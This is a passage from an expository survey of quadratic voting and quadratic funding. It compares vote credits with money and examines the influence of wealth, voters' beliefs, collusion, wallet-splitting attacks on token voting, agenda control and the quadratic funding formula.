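Members also have to know roughly how much later bills will matter to them. A member who thinks the rest of the term will matter half as much as it will values each credit at half its worth. That member casts twice as many votes as they should on early bills and uses four times as many credits. At 40 credits a bill instead of 10, a member who never noticed the mistake would run out after 250 of the 1,000 bills.

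With ten votes left in the term, the legislature is in the same position as the city. If credits expire, a member with 300 left at the last vote casts about three times as many votes as one with 30, even if both care equally about the outcome. Letting credits carry over to the next term solves this for members who expect to return, but a member about to retire still has no reason to save any.

Posner and the law professor Nicholas Stephanopoulos have proposed a credit system for US elections that would come closer to meeting these conditions than a one-day ballot does. Voters would receive credits at about age 18, with periodic top-ups, and could spend them in any election from local to national. The proposal doesn't specify how long the credits would last or how often the top-ups would come, and the value of a saved credit depends on both. Many voters would probably also spend most of their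 credits on presidential races.

### What money measures

Money has a steadier value than vote credits because people can spend it on many other things. But it measures willingness to pay, which grows with wealth.

Eguia and colleagues show how this changes their own theorem. Suppose that a person with wealth w gets well-being g(w) from it, and that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The amount that one more dollar adds is g′(w), which is smaller for richer people. In a large group, each voter pays next to nothing, so their wealth hardly changes and g′(w) stays the same throughout the vote. If a proposal would improve someone's life by s units of well-being, the most they will pay for it is

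s / g′(w)

dollars. This amount takes the place of the voter's value everywhere in the theorem, and the option that wins is the one with the greatest total willingness to pay.

*Implementation by Vote-Buying Mechanisms* (Eguia and Xefteris, 2021) reports that in 2019 a US household at the 80th percentile had an income of $142,000 and one at the 20th percentile had $28,000. Suppose that income stands in for wealth w and that g is the logarithm of w, a common choice under which a dollar adds well-being in proportion to 1/w. Someone with 0.001 units of well-being at stake would then pay up to $142 if they are from the richer household and $28 if they are from the poorer one. If one richer person supports a proposal and five poorer people oppose it, all with this same stake, the proposal passes because the supporter would pay $142 and the opponents would pay $140 in total.

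The usual defense of efficient outcomes applies here too. If the proposal failed, the supporter could pay the opponents to accept it and leave all six better off. Eguia and colleagues point out that every option except the one with the greatest total willingness to pay can be improved on in this way. But quadratic voting doesn't make the supporter compensate the opponents, and in a large electorate the supporter pays a tiny fraction of what the result is worth.

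The philosopher Ben Laurence and the economist Itai Sher made this their main objection in 2017. They argue that the voting rule a utilitarian, someone who wants the outcome with the greatest total well-being, should prefer depends on whether rich and poor disagree.

If the rich and the poor have the same mix of opinions, the money version chooses the better option. Among people of similar wealth, votes are proportional to the well-being at stake, so each wealth group would choose the option that is better for its members, and that option is the same for every group.

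If opinions divide by wealth, the money version can fail where majority rule succeeds. Suppose 80 poor people support a proposal and 20 rich people oppose it. Each rich person would lose one unit of well-being and pay $100 to avoid that. A dollar is worth five times as much to a poor person, so a poor person would pay $20 for one unit.

| Gain to each poor supporter | Total gain against total loss | Majority rule | Quadratic voting with money |
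|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 against 20, should fail | passes | fails, $160 to $2,000 |
| 1 | 80 against 20, should pass | passes | fails, $1,600 to $2,000 |
| 2 | 160 against 20, should pass | passes | passes, $3,200 to $2,000 |

Majority rule gets the top row wrong because the many poor supporters care very little. Quadratic voting gets the middle row wrong, as it would for any gain between 0.25 and 1.25. Laurence and Sher conclude that either rule could be better by utilitarian standards.

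Laurence and Sher doubt that a community using quadratic voting would choose to have the government compensate the losers afterwards. If the ballot asked whether to move $1 million from the winners to the losers, the losers would pay up to $1 million in total to get it and the winners up to $1 million to keep it, so the vote would be a tie.

Laurence and Sher also discuss Weyl's reply that if a tax system already redistributes as well as it can, a dollar is equally valuable to society whoever has it. This is because the chance to become rich encourages people to earn money that the government then taxes. The outcome with the greatest willingness to pay would then also be the best one. Weyl thinks rich countries are close enough to this for the argument to work as an approximation. Laurence and Sher aren't convinced, and add that a voting system has to work in bad times as well.

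Posner and Weyl accept that the objection has force in principle. One of their answers is to charge wealthier voters a higher price. Laurence and Sher had analyzed such a price and proved that, under price-taking, the rule that always maximizes total well-being is to charge each person the square of their votes divided by g′(w). If g is the logarithm, a given number of votes costs everyone the same share of their wealth, and people who care equally would buy equal numbers of votes. If the first vote cost a millionth of a voter's wealth, the richer household in the example would pay 14 cents for it and the poorer one 3 cents.

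Laurence and Sher don't recommend this rule, although it solves their problem in theory. Whoever sets the prices has to decide how much a dollar matters to people at each level of wealth. That is largely a moral judgment, and Laurence and Sher would rather not build it into a constitution. They also expect many people to find any wealth test for voting offensive, even one that favors the poor.

### Whether a different price would help

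A price that is the same for everyone can't remove the effect of wealth. Eguia and Xefteris worked out which social goals a large group can achieve by selling votes on a yes-or-no question when money has diminishing value. They allowed many different price schedules and showed that the result depends only on the schedule's *elasticity* for very small purchases, which is the percentage by which the total cost rises when a voter buys 1 percent more votes. The elasticity is 2 for the square price, 3 for the cube and 4 for the fourth power.

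Call the elasticity κ. In a large group, the winning side is almost always the one with the greater sum of

(willingness to pay)^ρ, where ρ = 1/(κ − 1).

With the square price, ρ is 1 and the rule adds up willingness to pay. A higher κ moves the result towards majority rule and a lower κ moves it towards the person willing to pay the most, as the exponent did under price-taking. In one example, a quarter of the voters would pay 10 units each for a proposal and the other three-quarters would pay 1 unit each to stop it. The proposal passes at any κ below about 3.1.

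Rules of this kind can achieve only these goals, whatever price they set for large purchases. Eguia and Xefteris give an example of a cost function built from a cosine and a logarithm. It looks nothing like a quadratic, but it has an elasticity of 2 near zero and leads to the same choices as a quadratic in large groups. This supports Weyl's earlier idea that only the price of the first small fraction of a vote matters. Their proof assumes that each voter's wealth and preferences are independent of other voters', and like the theorem for several options, it uses a lottery to pick the winner.

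A steeper price weakens the influence of wealth. The person from the $142,000 household has about five times the influence of the person from the $28,000 household under the square price, but 1.7 times under the fourth power. However, the exponent applies to the whole of s/g′(w), so it weakens the influence of s equally. A person who cares five times as much as someone equally wealthy would also have only 1.7 times the influence. The only way to reduce the influence of wealth without reducing that of s is to charge people different prices or give them a different currency.

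Eguia and Xefteris also read their model as a description of ordinary politics, in which people support causes by donating, lobbying and campaigning. On that reading, wealth already influences results under one person, one vote, so it is fair to compare quadratic voting with money to elections as they are. Posner and Weyl similarly suggest that votes bought openly could replace other ways of buying influence. Laurence and Sher want evidence for that, and think it is worse for the voting rule itself to favor the rich than for campaign spending to do so.

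### What equal credits measure

Equal credits keep wealth from affecting the vote, since no one can buy votes with dollars. In the example with 80 poor supporters and 20 rich opponents, if a credit is worth the same amount of well-being to everyone, votes are proportional to well-being and the vote has the right outcome in all three rows.

Laurence and Sher end their paper by recommending further study of quadratic voting with vote credits. Apart from the utilitarian question, they believe that citizens should have an equal opportunity to influence major public decisions, and that poor citizens lack this opportunity if votes cost money. Equal credits give everyone the same opportunity. They compare the voters to joint owners of several objects who negotiate over who gets which.

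But a credit isn't worth the same to everyone, because its worth is A/√B and A still differs between voters, even though B is now the same. A voter's willingness to pay in credits is their stake divided by A/√B, just as in dollars it was their stake divided by g′(w), the value of a dollar to them. Credits therefore give more influence to people who value a credit less because they have few other uses for it, much as dollars give more influence to people who value a dollar less because they have a lot of them.

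The neighbor on the school ballot gained influence this way, casting 10 votes on one question while each parent cast 3.2. Even if they had all cared equally about that question, the neighbor would have counted for about three parents, while the person from the $142,000 household counted for five.

A longer list of issues doesn't help if people's concerns still differ in the same proportion. In the legislature, a member who cares equally about all 1,000 votes casts 3.2 votes on each, while a member who cares just as much about each of 100 of them, and nothing about the rest, casts 10 on each of those. Credits have a nearly steady value for both members, as Lalley and Weyl's argument requires, but the second member has about three times the weight of the first whenever they disagree.

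Lalley and Weyl assume that credits are distributed fairly, meaning that the best outcome for society is the one with the greatest total value in credits. Under that definition, it is correct for the member with fewer concerns to have three times the weight. Someone who thinks equally strong feelings should count equally would have to reject the assumption, and with it the claim that the result is optimal.

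Equal shares of credits pass a test that economists use to judge whether goods are divided fairly. No voter would prefer to have cast somebody else's ballot, because every voter had the same number of credits and could have cast the same one. This holds even for the voter whose house stands in the way, who has far more to lose.

People with equal credits can also cast different numbers of votes. Each parent on the school ballot casts 32 votes and the neighbor casts 10, though the squares add up to 100 in both cases. *The relationship between the normalized gradient addition mechanism and quadratic voting* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2017) compares voting with equally distributed tokens to Hylland and Zeckhauser's procedure, in which the organizer scales each person's list of requests so that the squares add up to the same total. The two are equivalent when everyone spends an equal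 budget.

### What "efficient" means in credits

The money version of quadratic voting is meant to produce the outcome with the greatest total value in dollars. With credits, efficiency can only mean the greatest total value in credits. Neither outcome necessarily produces the greatest total well-being.

Credits can still leave every voter better off than majority rule does, an improvement that doesn't depend on comparing one person's gains with another's. Suppose three voters face three proposals. Each voter has a value of +3 for a different proposal and −1 for each of the other two. Majority rule rejects all three proposals by two votes to one, so everyone gets 0. With 100 credits each, the voters cast 9 votes for their favorite and 3 against each of the others. Every proposal passes by 9 to 6, and everyone gets 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.

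This works more generally under price-taking. If everyone agrees on how close each decision is, each decision goes to the side with the greater total of u/A. Together, the results then maximize the sum of everyone's gains, with each person's gains divided by their own A. No other set of results for the same list of decisions can make every voter better off, because it would have a greater sum.

Economists call an outcome with this property *Pareto efficient*. Posner and Weyl thought credits might achieve this narrower kind of efficiency, but they had no proof of it for strategic voters. It is also a weak property, because many different sets of results have it, usually including one that gives a single voter everything they want.

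Pareto efficiency in this sense also covers only the issues on the ballot. A vote with credits can reject a park and still be Pareto efficient, even if the park's supporters would have paid its opponents enough money to accept it.

Which outcome is efficient in credits can also change when the list of questions changes. Passing the proposal that one voter values at +10 and two at −4 has the greater total value in credits only if the two opponents care enough about the second question.

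## Voters' beliefs, collusion and control of the agenda

The arguments for quadratic voting with money and with credits both depend on people voting without colluding, judging the odds of changing the outcome alike, and facing questions that nobody chose to wear them down. Some critics doubt these assumptions and conclude that quadratic voting is unreliable with either currency. Goodman and Porter make this argument most directly, starting with voters' beliefs about the odds.

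### When the two sides judge the odds differently

Goodman and Porter use the same rule as Lalley and Weyl, in which a voter with B dollars at stake buys pB/2 votes, where p is the voter's estimate of the chance that one more vote would change the outcome. Voters can disagree about p and the outcome will still be efficient, as long as the average p, weighted by what each voter has at stake, is the same on both sides.

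Goodman and Porter expect the averages to differ, because organized groups can easily inform their members, while opponents without an organization have to guess. A union or trade association can also exaggerate, and members who trust it will buy more votes.

Suppose the taxpayers who would bear a project's cost put p at two in a million, and the people who would benefit put it at one in a million. The taxpayers buy twice as many votes per dollar at stake, so they defeat any project whose benefits are less than twice its costs.

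To estimate the loss, Goodman and Porter treat public spending as an amount that the two sides push up and down. With a twofold gap, spending stops where another dollar would still bring two dollars of benefit, which under their assumptions is half the right amount. For a gap of r to 1, their formula gives a waste of (r − 1)²/2 per dollar spent. That is 50 cents for a twofold gap and two dollars for a threefold gap, though they report one dollar for the threefold gap. The formula also approximates a curve with a straight line. An exact calculation on the same assumptions gives 39 cents and $1.30, which are still large losses.

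In a yes-or-no quadratic vote, a difference in how likely the two sides think they are to sway the result changes the outcome only if it is proportionally larger than the difference in their stakes. In Posner and Weyl's park example, supporters had $1,000,000 at stake and opponents had $22,000, so opponents could block the park only if they rated their chance of swaying the vote more than 45 times as high as supporters did. Majority rule would block the park regardless of voters' beliefs.

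The claim that quadratic voting is no more likely than one person, one vote to be efficient therefore depends on the size of these gaps, which Goodman and Porter don't measure. They conclude that quadratic voting would make things worse where concentrated interests, such as government contractors, already have too much influence, but could improve them where people with strong preferences have too little influence, as with gay rights.

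A fixed budget limits the damage from belief gaps. If a group persuades its members that every question is close, p rises by the same factor throughout the budget formula and cancels out. The group gains only by making one question seem closer than the others. A voter with 100 credits who values two questions at 30 and 40 casts 6 and 8 votes. If the group convinces this voter that the first question is twice as close, the votes become 8.3 and 5.5. In the money version, the same belief would double the votes on the first question.

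### What voters infer from their own opinions

Voters' beliefs would differ even if nobody tried to influence them. Weyl considers voters who don't know exactly how opinion divides. Each person's view is slight evidence about everyone else's, so supporters of a proposal expect more support for it than opponents do. If most people expect the proposal to win, its opponents think a close result more likely than its supporters do, so they buy more votes for the same stake.

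For example, suppose that all voters have equal amounts at stake and expect about 60 percent of the electorate to favor a proposal, without being sure. The proposal should pass if more than half favor it. By Weyl's formula it needs about 55 percent, because at that level each opponent buys 22 percent more votes than each supporter. The vote gives the wrong result only when support is between 50 and 55 percent. The two sides' total stakes are then nearly equal, so the welfare loss is small.

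Weyl calls this the underdog effect and argues that it limits itself. If it grew strong enough to make the favorite the likely loser, the favorite's supporters would become the ones who expected a close race. The waste in his examples never exceeds 5 percent. For California's referendum on same-sex marriage, he calculates a waste of 4 percent under quadratic voting and 47 percent under majority rule. When values are spread symmetrically around their average, majority rule is fully efficient and quadratic voting loses up to 2.2 percent. The general pattern behind these figures is one of his conjectures.

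Weyl also considers voters who simply misjudge the odds. Suppose each voter multiplies the true p by a random factor that averages 1, has a standard deviation of s and has nothing to do with the voter's values. If the average value is zero, the waste in a large electorate is

1/2 − 1/(2√(1 + s²)).

This is about 5 percent when s is 0.5 and 15 percent when s is 1. Majority rule wastes about 10 percent if values follow a bell curve, 24 percent in one version of the same-sex marriage example and 43 percent in a version with a fat tail. By the formula, s would have to reach about 0.76, 1.6 and 7 before majority rule did as well. (Weyl gives 57, 270 and 5,000 percent, which are the squares of these numbers.)

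If the average value isn't zero, people who overestimate their chance of changing the outcome of the vote can improve the result, because they buy more votes and so make it more expensive for an extremist to buy the election. *Expressive* voters, who buy votes partly for the satisfaction of stating a view, can have the same effect.

All of these results about mistakes hold only if voters' errors are unrelated to which side they are on. Weyl says that errors related to side would probably cause lasting inefficiency, possibly worse than the underdog effect, because rational inference would do little to limit them. He doesn't pursue this case because he considers it unrealistic, and he cites early experiments as reassuring. But Goodman and Porter describe this case. Weyl also acknowledges leaving out conversation before the vote and the effort of gathering information, both of which he calls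 crucial in real elections. His results therefore don't rebut Goodman and Porter's argument.

### Who votes, and how much they spend

Goodman and Porter's second objection is that voting takes effort. Suppose 200 people would each lose $1.01 from a proposal and one person would gain $100, and everyone puts p at 1/25. If voting takes no effort, the opponents together buy 4.04 votes and the supporter buys 2, so the proposal fails, as it should.

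Goodman and Porter then add a $1 cost of voting. They subtract it from each person's stake and find that the proposal passes under quadratic voting but would fail under one person, one vote. But a trip to the polls costs $1 whether or not the vote is decisive, so the $1 should be compared with the expected gain from voting. Under one person, one vote, that gain is 4 cents for each opponent and $4 for the supporter. Under quadratic voting, after paying for votes, it is 0.04 cents for each opponent and $4 for the supporter. Only the supporter expects to gain more than $1 under either rule, so only the supporter votes and the proposal passes under both.

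Kaplow and Kominers (2016), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, find a stronger version of the objection in John Ledyard's model of costly voting. In this model, people vote only if their expected gain exceeds their cost of voting, which varies randomly from person to person. Under one person, one vote, turnout in a large electorate is proportional to how much people care, and that alone produces the efficient result.

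Under quadratic voting, the gain from voting is p²B²/4, so turnout rises with the square of the stake. Those who turn out also buy votes in proportion to their stake. Total votes therefore rise with the cube of the stake, so a group with twice the stake casts eight times as many votes.

Kaplow and Kominers don't consider this the main problem, because in Ledyard's model hardly anyone votes in a large election. They cite estimates that one vote had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election and has about a 1 in 89,000 chance of deciding a race for the House of Representatives. People who vote despite these odds must do so mostly out of duty, pride or a wish to tell others that they voted. Low turnout doesn't change the result if these motives are unrelated to which side people are on, but any result is possible if they are related.

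The same motives may decide how many votes people buy. A voter with $10,000 at stake and a one in a million chance of being decisive should buy 0.005 votes, which cost $0.000025. A voter with the same chance and $100,000 at stake should buy ten times as many, for a quarter of a cent. Kaplow and Kominers doubt that anyone would go to the polls out of civic duty and then spend a fraction of a cent. They expect many people to round up to a dollar, which would buy each of these voters one vote and hide the difference in how much they care.

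A minority of such people can decide the outcome. Suppose a million people vote, a quarter of them spend $1 each, and the rest calculate exactly. The first group casts 250,000 votes. Given those votes, Kaplow and Kominers estimate that 750,000 calculating voters with $10,000 at stake would cast about 30,000 votes between them. If a tenth of those voters had $100,000 at stake, the total would still be under 60,000.

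People might instead spend in proportion to how much they care. Someone who cares ten times as much would then spend $100 instead of $10 and get about 3.2 times as many votes, but the theory requires ten times as many. Others might hold back because buying many votes looks like flaunting wealth. Kaplow and Kominers present this as informed speculation and conclude that quadratic voting could end up close to one person, one vote.

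Expiring credits avoid the problem of tiny payments because voters have no better use for them, but the result still depends on who turns out. Kaplow and Kominers also suggest that if voters receive an allowance of money and can keep what they don't spend, many might spend it all, which would again give everyone about the same number of votes.

### When voters want the same thing but know different amounts

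The equilibrium proofs assume private values, so they do not cover many decisions. For example, shareholders all want their company to prosper but disagree about which plan will do it, and the vote has to combine what they know.

Weyl expects quadratic voting to combine voters' information well in large groups. Under majority rule, news about, say, a bridge's safety changes the votes only of people who were nearly indifferent, whereas under quadratic voting everyone who hears the news can buy slightly more or fewer votes. Weyl constructed an example in which quadratic voting combines such information and majority rule doesn't, but he found the general problem too difficult to solve.

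When votes must be paid for, well-informed voters bear the cost of their own votes, while everybody benefits from a good decision. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* (Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas, 2025) compares quadratic prices with linear ones, under which each vote costs the same. It finds that quadratic prices can do worse when voters are uncertain, because the rising price discourages better-informed voters from casting enough votes.

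Their two-voter model shows how this happens. The voters can buy only whole votes, and both gain if the group picks the better option. Suppose that gain is 20 each, the first voter is right 80 percent of the time and the second 65 percent, and a tie counts as a bad decision. If the second voter buys one vote and the first buys none, the group is right 65 percent of the time, which is worth 13 on average to the first voter.

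The first voter could outvote the second by buying two votes. The group would then be right 80 percent of the time, which is worth 16. At a linear price the two votes cost 2, leaving 14, so the first voter buys them. At a quadratic price they cost 4, leaving 12, so the first voter buys none and the less informed voter decides. Quadratic voting also has a better equilibrium, in which the first voter buys one vote and the second buys none, but the voters may not reach it.

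The example depends on how the group settles ties. If it tosses a coin, the first voter can buy a single vote and force a tie whenever the two disagree. This raises the group's chance of being right to 72.5 percent and leaves the first voter with 13.5, so the bad equilibrium disappears. If a tie instead leaves the status quo in place and each option is equally likely to be the better one, quadratic and linear pricing have the same equilibria, by the conditions in an online appendix by Benhaim and colleagues. Quadratic pricing then has no disadvantage, although they state in the appendix that it does. The disadvantage can survive if ties usually lead to the wrong option.

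With three voters, giving each person one vote does at least as well as either price unless one voter is more accurate than a majority vote of all three. If each voter is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 78 percent of the time.

A two-voter game is weak evidence about a national referendum, but a large number of voters may not by itself make quadratic voting efficient. Liang's *A Study of Quadratic Voting* (2021) gives an example in which it is inefficient in a large population because some voters know more than others.

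Monroe and Waggoner propose collecting information separately from preferences. People first forecast what each option would do, using a prediction market or a system of wagers. They then vote under the quadratic-transfers mechanism, which combines their votes with the forecasts. Someone could forecast dishonestly to steer the vote, or vote for whichever option would earn them money on their forecast. Monroe and Waggoner designed the combination to resist both kinds of manipulation.

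### Groups that buy votes together

Under a square price, a sum of money buys more votes when several people split it. One person with $100 gets ten votes, while four people who spend $25 each get twenty. A group that plans together also has a reason to spend more in total, because each vote benefits all its members. Weyl shows that a group of M people who maximize their joint gain buys M times as many votes as its members would if they acted separately.

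Goodman and Porter illustrate collusion by giving the person with $100 at stake three allies with $1 each at stake. Acting separately, the four buy 2.06 votes and lose to the 200 opponents' 4.04. Goodman and Porter then divide the main supporter's $4 equally among the four and report a win by 4.06 to 4.04. Their total includes the 0.06 votes the allies bought when acting separately, but the same money buys almost nothing when added to a first dollar. The correct total is about 4.001 votes, so the proposal still narrowly loses. Their conclusion holds anyway, because a group that planned its spending wouldn't stop at $4. With $103 at stake between them, each member should buy 2.06 votes, and the proposal passes by 8.24 to 4.04.

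In large electorates, collusion is most dangerous when one side is the clear favorite. In the example with values from −10 to +30, the supporters' lead settled at about 3.16 votes. One opponent would have to pay 10 units to reverse it, but two who share the purchase pay 2.5 units each. About 1,900 of the 10,001 voters would lose more than that if the proposal passed, and any two of them could overturn the result. Neither would be tempted to back out, because once one has paid, the other can secure the result for another 2.5 units.

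Weyl thinks that two forces limit collusion. In an evenly matched contest, each member of a colluding group does better by secretly buying fewer votes than promised. When one side is the favorite, this temptation is weaker, but voters who suspect collusion expect a closer result and may buy more votes, which makes the favorite's win more expensive to overturn.

For an electorate the size of California's, with a fat-tailed distribution of values, Weyl estimates that three to seven colluders could do serious damage if nobody suspected them and none of them cheated. If they could cheat, doing serious damage would take nearly 100 people when one side was the favorite. If the public expected a plot by the 100 strongest opponents of same-sex marriage, the waste would be about 0.5 percent, compared with 0.058 percent without a plot, and serious harm would take roughly a thousand colluders. Weyl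 labels these results claims, not conjectures.

Kaplow and Kominers question both defenses. Voters would have to learn about collusion from something like polls, which are too small to detect a few colluders, who wouldn't answer honestly anyway. Members of a church, union or party may also buy extra votes out of loyalty, despite the selfish temptation to buy fewer.

In *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, Robin Hanson argues that any organized bloc's chance of deciding an election grows with the number of votes it controls. Under ordinary voting, this stops affecting members' behavior once they are all sure to vote and know which way to vote. Under quadratic voting, members also buy more votes as the bloc grows, without limit. He later added that members can gain by trading votes with each other under either system, and that this gain also keeps growing with the bloc.

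A reader replied that Hanson had it backwards, arguing that the faster the price of extra votes rises, the more people gain by getting someone else to cast them. On this view, one person, one vote is the extreme case, because no one can buy an extra vote at any price.

Majority rule limits one kind of collusion better than quadratic voting does, but it encourages another. If v votes cost v^a, a group of M members who coordinate their own purchases multiply their votes by M^(1/(a − 1)). A bloc of ten casts ten times as many votes under the square price, about three times as many under the cube, and no more than before under majority rule. But under majority rule, a person who wants a second vote can get it only by influencing another voter, so the incentive to bribe or recruit is stronger.

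Goodman and Porter add that donors can legally spend money to recruit voters. A donor with $10,000 can buy 100 votes or spend some of the money on advertising. If each dollar of advertising wins 0.05 votes, the donor should stop buying votes after spending $100, when the next dollar would also buy 0.05 votes. Spending the other $9,900 on advertising then wins 495 votes, if advertising keeps working at that rate. Giving voters credits instead of money doesn't prevent this, because donors can still spend money on persuasion.

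Groups can also collude when voters use expiring credits. Suppose two voters have 100 credits each, and each cares about a different question. Acting alone, each casts 10 votes on their own question. If they agree to spend 50 credits each on both questions, each question gets 14.1 votes. If M people with M separate concerns split their credits this way, each person's question gets √M times as many votes, without any payments between members.

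Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, reach a similar conclusion about groups whose members have similar interests. They study online organizations that allocate votes by how many crypto tokens people hold. A square-root rule should reduce the power of large holders, but it reduces the power of a bloc less when its tokens are spread across many members. Square-root voting can therefore concentrate power in large blocs.

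### One person with many accounts

A person who can open several accounts doesn't need allies. Someone who spends w credits from one account gets √w votes. Splitting the credits equally among n accounts gives

n × √(w/n) = √(nw)

votes, which is √n times as many. With 10,000 credits, one account casts 100 votes and a hundred accounts cast 1,000.

A false account is even more useful if the organizer gives every account its own allowance of credits. Each false account then adds as many votes as a real voter could cast on the same question, just as a false registration does under majority rule. Governments already keep voter rolls to prevent this.

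Anyone can open a crypto wallet, however, and organizations that vote with crypto tokens often cannot tell who owns which wallet. In *Concave is the New Linear*, Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026) study rules that base voting power on a wallet's balance and let holders keep their tokens after voting. They prove that no fixed fee per wallet can prevent holders from splitting their balances, although some designers had hoped that the fees for opening and using wallets would make splitting too expensive.

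Under the square-root rule, someone who splits their tokens among many wallets gets the most votes by leaving as many tokens in each wallet as they paid in fees to open it. If the fee is one token, someone with 10,000 tokens opens 5,000 wallets with one token each and casts 5,000 votes. If the fee is four tokens, they open 1,250 wallets with four tokens each and cast 2,500 votes. Higher fees reduce the votes per token, but doubling the tokens still doubles the votes, so voting power is proportional to wealth, which the square root was supposed to prevent.

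The theorem applies to any rule under which votes rise with a wallet's balance but each extra token adds fewer votes than the one before, which includes the other rules that designers have proposed to weaken large holders. A steeper discount for large balances helps an attacker, because honest holders who keep their tokens in one wallet lose more votes.

Bennett and colleagues estimated the cost of such an attack by replaying the ten most recent finalized proposals at each of five large organizations. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, matching all the honest votes would take about $303 million in tokens with one vote per token, but only about $75,000 under the square-root rule. The same $75,000 in a single wallet would produce 0.38 percent of the votes needed. Honest holders might vote in greater numbers if they noticed an attack, which would raise its cost, but the attack starts out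 about 4,000 times cheaper than it would be with one vote per token.

The most direct remedy is to give each verified person one account. Bennett and colleagues point out that this works only if buying or faking an identity costs more than the attacker could gain by winning. They also suggest requiring approval in a second vote where each token counts equally, so an attacker who gets around the square-root rule would still need a majority of the tokens.

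False identities are a smaller threat to a public vote paid for in money. Weyl estimates that to make a significant difference, a very determined Californian would need to pose as one or two dozen people if nobody suspected the deception, and as hundreds of thousands if the public partly expected it.

### Who writes the ballot

Under a fixed budget, anyone who can add a question can take votes away from the others. Suppose a voter has 100 credits and only one question to spend them on, with a value of 6. The voter casts 10 votes. If somebody adds a second proposal that would cost this voter 8, and both look equally close, the voter casts 8 votes against the threat and has only 6 left for the first question. More threats of the same size reduce this further:

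| Number of added threats | Votes on the first question | Votes against each threat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – |
| 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

Abram Demski raised this problem in his discussion of a legislature that uses an allowance of votes. One party can introduce red-herring bills that the other can't safely ignore. Suppose two parties of 50 members each have equal and opposing stakes in a question, so the vote would be a 500–500 tie. If one party adds a single threatening bill that its own members don't care about, the other party has only 300 votes left for the first question and loses it by 200, even if the threatening bill fails.

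A red herring works only if its targets think it might pass. If they think a vote against it is a tenth as likely to matter as a vote on the first question, they each cast 9.9 votes on the first question and 1.3 against the red herring. But the party that introduced it could then pass it by spending just 2 of each member's 100 credits. So the targets can't safely ignore it, especially if they can't see how the other side is voting. They can retaliate with red herrings of their own, and then both parties spend credits on bills that nobody wants.

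Letting members save credits reduces the effect of one threat but not of many. In the legislature with 1,000 equally important bills and 10,000 credits per member, each member casts 3.2 votes on each bill. Adding one bill that matters eight times as much lowers this to 3.1, and adding a hundred such bills lowers it to 1.2. Hanson noted in his earlier Overcoming Bias post that once people can move votes between elections, they have to watch more closely who sets the agenda. Each election then affects how many votes people have left for other elections.

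Whoever writes the ballot can also combine questions. Someone who values one proposal at +6 and another at −8 will vote against a bill that contains both, and the vote won't show that they wanted the first. Fábrega and colleagues find that such packages make an organization's voting less diverse, because people who disagree about the parts may agree on the whole. The problem remains even when voters pay with money. A bill that combines a proposal with a net value of +15 and one with a net value of −10 can pass, although the group would do better to pass the first alone.

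The money version protects voters from red herrings, because under price-taking a new question doesn't change how many votes they buy on the old one. But in small groups it creates a different reason to make proposals, because voters' payments go back to the group. In Posner and Weyl's example with Anne, Bruce and Carla, thirty people pay a total of $840 for their votes. If a 31st voter with no stake in the project had proposed it, and each payment were split equally among the other voters, the proposer would collect $28.

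In 2017, the political scientists John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn studied proposal incentives under quadratic voting. The incentive from refunds shrinks as a group grows, because each voter pays less. In the evenly matched electorate of 10,001 voters, the average refund was only about 0.002 units.

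## Quadratic funding and the division of money among projects

In discussions of quadratic voting, "budget allocation" can mean dividing a voter's credits among questions or dividing public money among projects. The examples so far are of the first kind, in which each voter spreads 100 credits over questions that each pass or fail. But a city may also have $1 million to divide among forty projects, and then the vote has to determine an amount for each one. Even if residents vote with credits, the city needs another formula to turn their votes into dollars, and theorems about choosing one option don't show which formula is best.

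*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2019) proposes *quadratic funding*, the formula with the best-known proof. Instead of spending credits, people donate their own money to projects, and a sponsor, such as a government or a charity, adds more. Many sponsors already match donations at a fixed ratio. New York City, for example, used to add six dollars to each dollar of a small donation to a local election campaign. Under quadratic funding, the ratio depends on how many people give and how equal their donations are.

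### The formula and its proof

A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If four people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 4 and the project receives $16. The donors pay $4 of this and the sponsor pays the other $12.

| Donations to one project | Project receives | Sponsor pays |
|---|---|---|
| One of $4 | $4 | $0 |
| Two of $2 | $8 | $4 |
| Four of $1 | $16 | $12 |
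| One hundred of $1 | $10,000 | $9,900 |

To see why anyone would want this, write c for one donor's gift, S for the sum of everyone's square roots, and F for the project's funding, which is S². Write V(F) for what that funding is worth to the donor in dollars, and V′(F) for what one more dollar of funding is worth to them. The donor chooses c to make

V(F) − c

as large as possible. A small increase in the gift raises the project's funding by S/√c times as much, so the donor stops giving when V′(F) × S/√c = 1, or

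V′(F) = √c / S.

Adding this up over all the donors gives S/S = 1, so the donors together value one more dollar for the project at exactly one dollar. This is Samuelson's condition for the efficient amount of a public good.

In the four-donor example, S is 4, so an extra cent from any donor brings the project four cents. Each donor therefore stops giving when another dollar for the project is worth 25 cents to them. Suppose each donor values funding of F at 2√F dollars. The $16 is then worth $8 to each donor, or $32 in total, for a net gain of $16. Without a subsidy, each would stop giving when another dollar for the project was worth a dollar to them. The four would give $1 between them, for a net gain of $7.

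The square root of a gift corresponds to the number of votes in quadratic voting, where v votes cost v² dollars. At the margin, one more vote raises the project's funding by 2S, where S is the sum of the square roots of all gifts to the project, no matter who buys it. Quadratic voting with money needs the assumption of price-taking to make everyone's votes equally powerful at the margin, whereas in quadratic funding this follows from the funding formula.

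In funding, as in voting, only the quadratic rule is efficient. Freitas and Maldonado (2022), in *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information*, compare formulas that raise each gift to some power, add up the results and raise the sum to the inverse power. Quadratic funding uses a power of one-half. If everyone gives something, a higher power provides too little money and a lower power too much.

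The proof assumes that each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. A bridge breaks this assumption because half a bridge is worth nothing, so nobody will give unless they expect others to. Buterin and colleagues suggest letting people pledge and withdraw money until a project has enough support.

Like the money version of quadratic voting, the theorem measures benefits in dollars, so wealth affects the result in the same way. *A Mild Critique of Quadratic Funding*, an essay that otherwise welcomes the method, objects that a donation shows only that the donor would rather give the money than keep it.

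### When the sponsor's money runs out

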